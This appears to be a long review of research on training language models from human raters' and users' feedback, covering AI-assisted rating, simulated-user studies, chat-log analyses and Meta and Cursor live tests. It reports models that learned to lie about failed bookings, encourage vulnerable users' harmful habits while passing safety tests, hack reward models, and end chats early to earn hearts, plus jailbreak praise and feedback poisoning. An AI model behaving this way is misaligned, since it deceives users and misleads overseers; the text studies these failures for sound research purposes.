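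In the same study, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write such reviews. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one, which gave the researchers known faults to look for. Contractors then rated competing criticisms of the code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT the way chatbots are trained. CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

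CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so the developer had to decide how many false alarms to accept. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. Contractors given a draft often deleted comments from it and less often added their own.

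OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found nothing, and a person who has just read a complaint may be more likely to agree with it.

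Because of the cost, McAleese and colleagues did not train one coding model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. People may also prefer criticisms that are no more useful than others. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), people preferred one system's criticisms to those of two others, but all three systems' criticisms led to about equally good revised answers.

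In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested other forms of help on 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, bias, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Three raters voted on each question. In one condition, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

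Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. But raters became much worse at catching the AI's errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's help. For Gemini, accuracy on such questions fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Help raised accuracy on the questions that the AI already got right, where a developer least needs a human. The share of unsafe plans that raters recognised also fell, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's and 84.9% with Gemini's.

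Offering raters alternatives did not encourage much independent thought. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random from three. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

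Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so some of the decline may be due to differences between the groups of raters. Accuracy on one set of factual questions fell 26 points when raters had help from Sonnet, possibly in part because neither assistant could search the web. Even so, training on assisted ratings carries some of the same risk as training on scores that contractors secretly copy from a chatbot.

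### AI graders with people for the doubtful cases

A developer can instead let an AI grader handle most answers and send people only those it grades with low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters had to judge as accurate or inaccurate. The AI grader searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed.

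The AI grader was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the grader's confidence was 62% or lower, the human vote was right on 71.3% and the grader on 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the grader's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people judging only about 15% of the material.

The researchers then tried ten kinds of AI help on the 280 doubtful sentences. Raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did best when they saw only the search results and selected quotations and had to decide for themselves. They rated about 38 more of the 280 sentences correctly with this help, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

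As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing a form of help after introducing it.

Dividing the work has proved harder on other tasks. In the 2026 experiment, which Jain also led, someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the human vote would have been right 78.0% of the time, well above either alone. None of the practical rules that Shi and colleagues tried came close to that on average. Even the best rule for each combination of task and method averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The fact-checking system had a more reliable measure of its own confidence and handled only one kind of question.

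Raters may also need to record their own judgement before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to make their own decision first. The developer could also compare the unaided and assisted judgements of each item to see whether the advice had corrected a mistake or caused one.

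## Simulations and chat-log studies of learning from users

Ordinary users choose which answers to react to, and react to only a few, whereas the raters in the experiments above judged every answer researchers gave them. Companies such as Meta and Cursor can test on live users how training on users' reactions affects a model, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on simulated users and public chat logs.

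### Who presses thumbs-up

Volunteered feedback can favour the worse of two answers even when every rating is sincere. In an invented example, a chatbot's candid answers satisfy more users than its flattering ones, but flattered users are more likely to press thumbs-up.

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) |
| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 0.5% | 2% |
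| Thumbs-up received | 3.5 | 12 |

A developer that counted thumbs-up would find the flattering style ahead by more than three to one. More data would not help, because with a million answers in each style, the candid style would get 3,500 thumbs-up and the flattering style 12,000. A much smaller difference in clicking would also mislead the developer, because the flattering style would get more thumbs-up than the candid one if its satisfied users pressed the button more than 0.58% of the time.

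The number of clicks depends on both how many users are satisfied and how readily they click, and the developer sees only the combined result. The developer could separate the two by asking a random sample of users whether the answer helped, provided most of them replied. The survey would still measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since a user can be satisfied with an answer that gives the wrong legal deadline.

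### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used another AI model to write tens of thousands of opening situations of four kinds.

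- Therapy-style chats, in which a user wants encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling.
- Bookings, in which the booking tool fails but the user can't see the error.
- Advice for a user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- Political questions that reveal the user's own opinion.

No people took part. A second copy of Llama played the user in most conversations and rated each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini took this role in the advice conversations, where Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, then repeated the cycle with new conversations.

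Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one chat, a pharmacist considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice. When a booking failed, the model told the user it had succeeded or questioned whether they really wanted to travel.

In these first runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only some users were easily manipulated. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily manipulated, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still advising the rest properly.

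Such a small group could have this effect because the background notes let the model tell its members from other users and give each group answers it would approve of. If the model had to answer everyone alike, encouraging a gambler would lose far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. The notes did not have to mention gullibility. In another test, half the users were easily manipulated and the only visible difference between the groups was their favourite colour, which the model learned to use to tell them apart.

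Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot with stored memories of its users has much more information that it could use to tailor its tricks to each user.

### Safeguards that failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

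They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter was consistently best. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

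Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on approval. When only 2% of users were easily manipulated, the trained model scored no differently from the original. These tests do not include the background notes that triggered the harmful answers, so a developer would need to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on.

### How far simulated users support the conclusion

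Some features of the simulation made harmful behaviour more likely. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice conversations the researchers made harmful choices turn out well, which could raise the user's later ratings. A language model playing a gullible person may also reward answers that few real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, and say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

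They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. This is reasonable, and Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, gave similar results, so the effect is probably not limited to one model. But the simulation cannot show how large that minority is, how easily a real chatbot could recognise its members, or how often they would rate answers. An eighth of the simulated conversations produced a usable label, compared with about 1% or fewer in the thumbs-up example above. The signal from a vulnerable group could therefore be much weaker in practice, although a very popular product might still collect plenty of it.

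Evidence from real people would help, but testing these situations on users would be expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues instead cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with paid raters. Chandna and colleagues later found flaws in that experiment's code, so it provides weaker support than it seemed to in 2024.

### What chat logs reveal about praise and complaints

Chat logs contain real people's reactions, but researchers cannot always tell what a user wanted or whether a complaint was justified. Two public collections are particularly common. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people test models, often with odd or ill-defined requests. WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations.

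In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations between users and language models. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare.

Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both collections, requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Many of these requests in LMSYS came from people attempting a jailbreak, who praised the model to encourage harmful output. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore make some jailbreaks more effective. Some praise in WildChat was more useful, since the requests that led to praised answers there were the best written on average.

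The researchers therefore focused on requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or after also reading the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the 80 fairly short, human-written questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

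| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Including the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on the complex questions in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. Suppose a user asks for a letter about a broken boiler and later complains that it is too long. Training the model on the original request paired with a shortened letter would teach it to write short letters for all users, including those who asked for full details.

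The method for finding complaints may also have contributed. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Some of the noise in the training data therefore came from the detector rather than from users.

### Learning from the user's next message

A complaint often applies to only part of an answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that adjusts the relevant words and needs no separate detector. The model calculates how probable each word fragment of an answer is, given the conversation so far. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the input. The training signal for each fragment is:

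signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes fragments with a positive signal more likely and fragments with a negative signal less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model replies with a full sentence, and the user repeats the instruction, which gives the unnecessary words a negative signal. As a made-up illustration, if the probability of one fragment fell from 0.6 to 0.1, its signal would be about −1.8. When the next message is about something else, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

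The researchers trained four open-weight models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on all five main measures, which covered chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing, and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the chat test but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

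Selecting conversations with feedback helped. When trained on a random sample of 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on the chat test and lost 0.6 on mathematics and coding. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy the logged answers, did far worse. It halved Qwen3-4B's chat score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because some answers came from older, weaker models.

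These results are more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' results on complex questions, but the two studies used different models and tests, so they do not show which method is better. The logged answers came from OpenAI's models rather than the models being trained, so a developer that trained on reactions to its own model's answers might get a clearer signal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to individual preferences, such as a casual and concise style. After 50 exchanges, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. But all of these users were simulated, and in this test Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, so real people might have preferred the adapted model less often. The researchers warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to make the model unsafe. If the next message pushes for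 a harmful answer, training could make that answer more likely.

### Corrections that AI graders miss

Researchers may also underestimate the value of feedback because they rely on AI graders. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by having models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback.

In one part of the study, the researchers planted 2,000 errors in answers to difficult questions, many of them about programming or mathematics. One kind of error left out an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive accounts. Without that condition, the command would delete every account. An AI model wrote the feedback on these errors. In the other part, the researchers used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that would apply to anyone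 asking the same question. This excluded personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan.

For the real complaints, a larger model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while a smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. Another AI grader then compared the two revisions, with ties allowed. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the grader chose it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The grader seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections, and it was more likely to miss errors that a model could not fix without help.

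The figures for real conversations are uncertain because an AI grader also decided whether each issue was resolved, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The grader also read the complaint when deciding, which favored revisions made using it. The results for planted errors are more reliable. The larger model fixed 95.6% of these errors with feedback and 86.3% without. Where only feedback had led to a fix, the grader chose the correct answer 54.6% of the time.

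This may explain part of the poor performance that Liu and colleagues found, since they also used AI graders. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any models. Their results show that users can supply information a model lacks, but don't show that training on it will improve the model's answers to other people. Several tests in the self-distillation study also used AI graders, which could have missed similar errors.

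### Learning every night

The two log studies that trained models on real chats used fixed sets of past conversations. A model that keeps learning while deployed produces its own future training data, so early mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed this process in 127 runs, some covering a simulated year. A small Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

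Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model had to find and buy a suitable product. Kongsilp tested the model on separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. When the judge used the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and then held steady. When the model judged its own work, the average reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. The score also fell when the model could read the user's reaction, and five runs of this kind averaged 5 after a year.

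A separate model that scored users' reactions worked better, but it could score a failed attempt highly when the user was polite. One simulated shopper left without buying anything and warmly thanked the assistant for trying. The scoring model gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such examples on the first night.

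Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their training examples were real successes. The stricter reader accepted only about two examples a day, while the judge that knew the outcome accepted about 20. Whether this scarcity caused the decline is unknown.

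Even a model that read users' reactions perfectly would fail if users could not tell whether the task had succeeded. A second set of runs simulated customer service in which customers could not see the company's database. They often sincerely thanked the model for bookings or cancellations it had not completed correctly. About 80% of the accepted conversations were failures, and the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 23% to 4% on test tasks in a month. When training used only true successes, the score still fell to 13%. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and performance on retail and telecom tasks dropped.

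All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopper. The guidelines for the stricter reader included an example almost identical to the polite farewell that had caused the earlier failures, so its success on WebShop was not an independent test. Most settings had only three to five runs. The models were tiny, and nearly all they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps. The study is therefore a warning about unattended learning, but it does not predict how fast a commercial chatbot would decline. A developer could reduce the risk by testing each new checkpoint on fixed tasks and using confirmed outcomes, such as returned goods, as well as what users write.

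### Hostile users

Some users give bad feedback on purpose, and people have tried to teach chatbots offensive behaviour since at least Microsoft's Tay in 2016. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls. They trained a small model to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users who contributed about ten each. Half the users labelled everything correctly and the rest were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

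The best filter used each user's whole record. The researchers trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels differed from the predictions too often, the filter removed all of that user's labels. For the remaining users, it removed only the labels that differed.

| Treatment of the labels | Error rate of the trained classifier |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 31% |
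| Remove suspicious users entirely | 23% |
| Remove suspicious labels, ignoring who gave them | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% |
| Remove exactly the false labels (possible only in a simulation) | 8% |

When all the users were helpers, the best filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it discarded some honest labels. A user with an unusual but sincere opinion can look like a troll, which is similar to the problem with agreement checks for paid raters.

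No method the researchers tried lowered the error rate when trolls wrote subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The rate was 21% without filtering and 28% with the filter that had worked best against ordinary trolls. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these messages, so the models had little basis for spotting the false labels.

Ju and colleagues also examined conversations from the public release of Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Crowd workers rated 31% of users' messages as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. As before, considering a user's other messages made it easier to identify bad ones. This part of the study tested the detection of bad messages, not false ratings, and the researchers did not examine whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

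A 2025 study found that a single malicious user's feedback could plant lasting false claims in a language model. Developers can limit how much each account contributes, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts.

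## Live tests of training on user reactions

Meta has published live tests of training on user reactions for two of its chat products, and the coding company Cursor has done so for its assistant. Such tests can show how people respond to a product trained on their reactions, which simulations and old chat logs cannot.

All three reports rely on A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is therefore an effect of the change. The conclusion applies only to what the company measured, so a test that counts hearts can show that users gave more hearts, but not that the answers became more accurate. The companies ran the tests, chose the measures and decided what to publish, and outsiders can't check the results without the companies' data.

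### Training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train the model.

They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with new users returning. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, since someone who likes the chatbot on the first day is more likely both to give hearts and to return.

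The reward model started as a small Llama 3 model and learned from a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation. A random million would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%. The model estimated the probability that a reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, although Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts.

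The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reacted to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from paid raters' comparisons, and differed only in the weight on hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

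| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% rise runs from under 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent although Meta had randomised users, and a single user may leave dozens of hearts. If such clustering raised the variance by about 17%, the smaller rise would no longer be statistically significant, whereas the larger one would remain significant even after a ninefold increase.

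### What the extra hearts cost

Han's team describes the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between rewards are meaningful. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version implies that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. The loss is modest, and the estimate comes from a reward model, not from people who read the new answers. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, so the claim that the training maintained helpfulness and safety is only roughly true.

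The most visible change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also began ending conversations, overusing phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In one conversation the user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

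Hearts given to farewells probably don't explain most of the 28% rise. If a reply with "bye" earns hearts at twice the usual rate, two extra farewells per hundred replies would add only about 2% to the total. But ending conversations early could also raise the figure, because the test measured hearts per reply. Suppose the baseline sends 10,000 replies and receives ten hearts. If the new version says goodbye too soon and sends a fifth fewer replies, but still receives ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%. Checking for this would require the number of hearts per user, but the published results give only the rate per reply.

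Han and colleagues concluded that the moderate weighting gave a better balance. They also suggested counting the heart reward only when a reply meets a minimum helpfulness score. This would prevent a charming farewell from making up for an unhelpful answer, as it can with a simple weighted sum.

It is also unclear whether the extra hearts made anyone more likely to return. Even if the earlier correlation were entirely causal, raising the rate of heart reactions by 0.028 percentage points would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

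### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta's other project, CharacterFlywheel, relied mainly on paid raters to improve the AI characters that users create and chat with in its apps. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Their stated goal was engagement, because the characters are meant more for entertainment and companionship than for information.

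In each cycle, software took a sample of users' conversations, filtered it for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% of it had to be opening exchanges. Raters read the character's description and the conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some poor replies. A reward model learned from their choices and guided the training of the next version. Raters, rather than users, therefore made most of the judgements.

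Meta normally served the new version to 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, and compared the two for a week. It reported two measures. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, so someone who chats on two days out of seven counts as 2/7. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who were active at least once during the week.

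Depth can be misleading unless it is read together with breadth. Suppose 100 heavy users send 50 messages each and 100 light users send ten each, for an average of 30. If a new version drives away half of the light users, breadth falls, but the average among the remaining users rises to about 37 even though nobody sends more messages.

| Version | Reward model prefers it, user traffic | Reward model prefers it, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
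|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but only six did in their detailed figures. Both gains were statistically significant in four of those six. That is still a good result for a measure as noisy as user behaviour.

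New features also contributed to the gains. Version 9 let users request pictures, and the team credits this feature with the version's only gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth. In version 10, the characters also sent pictures unprompted. A/B tests of such releases measure the combined effect of new features and new training.

One experiment did isolate the effect of where the training prompts came from. The researchers trained the same checkpoint on prompts from conversations with either the latest version of the model or older versions. Prompts from the latest version produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

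### Why version 12 failed

Before a release, the team used its reward model to compare the new version's replies with the old version's. For version 12, the new replies scored higher on 70.7% of prompts from users, the highest figure in the project, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Real users then engaged slightly less deeply, and the drop was barely statistically significant.

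Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. On the kind of conversation used in training, version 12 had started giving replies that the reward model could not score reliably. It earned high scores there by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which did not help it on other conversations. The main reward came from paid raters' choices, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

The team then set a ceiling: the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. A higher figure suggests that training has gone too far, even though it looks like a bigger improvement.

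A limit makes sense, but there is little evidence for this particular number. Version 11 scored 66.5% and did very well with users. The team states that versions 13 to 15 stayed under the ceiling, yet version 14 scored 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest gain in breadth. The gap in scores between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, but this is based on only one failure.

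Developers also need to keep collecting new choices from raters. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted raters' choices in October's interactive chats only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Training on the October data raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

### Four problems with training on thumbs

Nie and colleagues at Meta also trained models to predict user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing mostly agreed with the reward model built on raters' choices. The team still decided not to use the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

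- Late reactions. If the chatbot asks the user with the broken boiler when it stopped working, the user answers the question and presses nothing. The thumbs-up comes with the final letter. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- Endings. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. Training would reward flattery, a problem the researchers connect with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
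- Different uses. The balance of positive and negative reactions varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- Earlier messages. The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the latest reply.

The heart experiment supports the point about endings particularly well because it produced the same fault in a different product. The other three reasons are plausible, but the researchers published no live test comparing a version trained directly on thumbs with one trained on raters' choices.

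They still used the predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as extra scores when choosing which of several replies to include in supervised fine-tuning. This is safer than reinforcement learning because it selects only from replies that existing models already write, which leaves less room to find and exaggerate a reward model's errors.

### Engagement is not welfare

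The best argument for using engagement as a training target is that people show what they enjoy by how they spend their time. If a user comes back the next day to a chatbot that plays a pirate, that is direct evidence that they enjoyed the conversation, which a rater could only guess. It would also be odd for a product meant to entertain to ignore whether its users are entertained.

But the same behaviour can have different causes. One person might send a character 40 more messages a week because the stories have become funnier, while another sends 40 more because the character is always available at 2 a.m., and stops calling friends. Both raise depth by the same amount. A user who gets good advice about an argument with a partner and closes the app has benefited more than one who spends the evening going over it again, but is less engaged. Maximising engagement favours the longer conversation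 in each case, unless another part of the reward offsets this.

A week is also too short to settle the matter. Users may spend extra time with a new version because it is unfamiliar, and the effect may fade. Dependence or isolation may take months to appear. Meta's chart of cumulative engagement covers a longer period, but the company acknowledges that model updates do not account for all the growth. A better test would keep a random group of users on an older version for several months, and ask both them and users of newer versions how they feel about the time they spend with the chatbot. Even if few people responded, the survey would address the right question.

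Optimising for conversation can also weaken other abilities. Before launch, version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. This drop may be acceptable for fictional characters, since few users ask them to solve equations, but it would be more serious in a general assistant.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers' reactions tend to depend more on whether an answer works. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, first trained on live reactions for Tab, a feature that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit.

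Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to others. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

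The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of programming. Users mainly saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a worthwhile improvement but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 28% figure.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt by the developers of the training system RLinf to reproduce the method. They did not have enough real users, so they used an AI judge to score the suggestions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of ten. This shows that the training can raise a judge's scores, but it does not independently confirm Cursor's results with programmers.

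Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that edits whole projects and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and turns users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the weights, runs automated tests for serious regressions and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Users usually react within an hour of Composer proposing an edit.

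Cursor reported that in A/B testing of Composer 1.5, its measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these figures are. The faster responses may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since people are more patient with a faster tool.

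Cursor has not disclosed the exact reward. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. He also called live training "pretty inefficient" and said the model must already be good, because people won't use a bad one or give feedback on it. The model therefore learns most of its skills from simulated tasks. In a simulation, it can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, which gives a much clearer signal than a single attempt for one user, and its failures don't annoy users.

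### How Composer avoided bad scores

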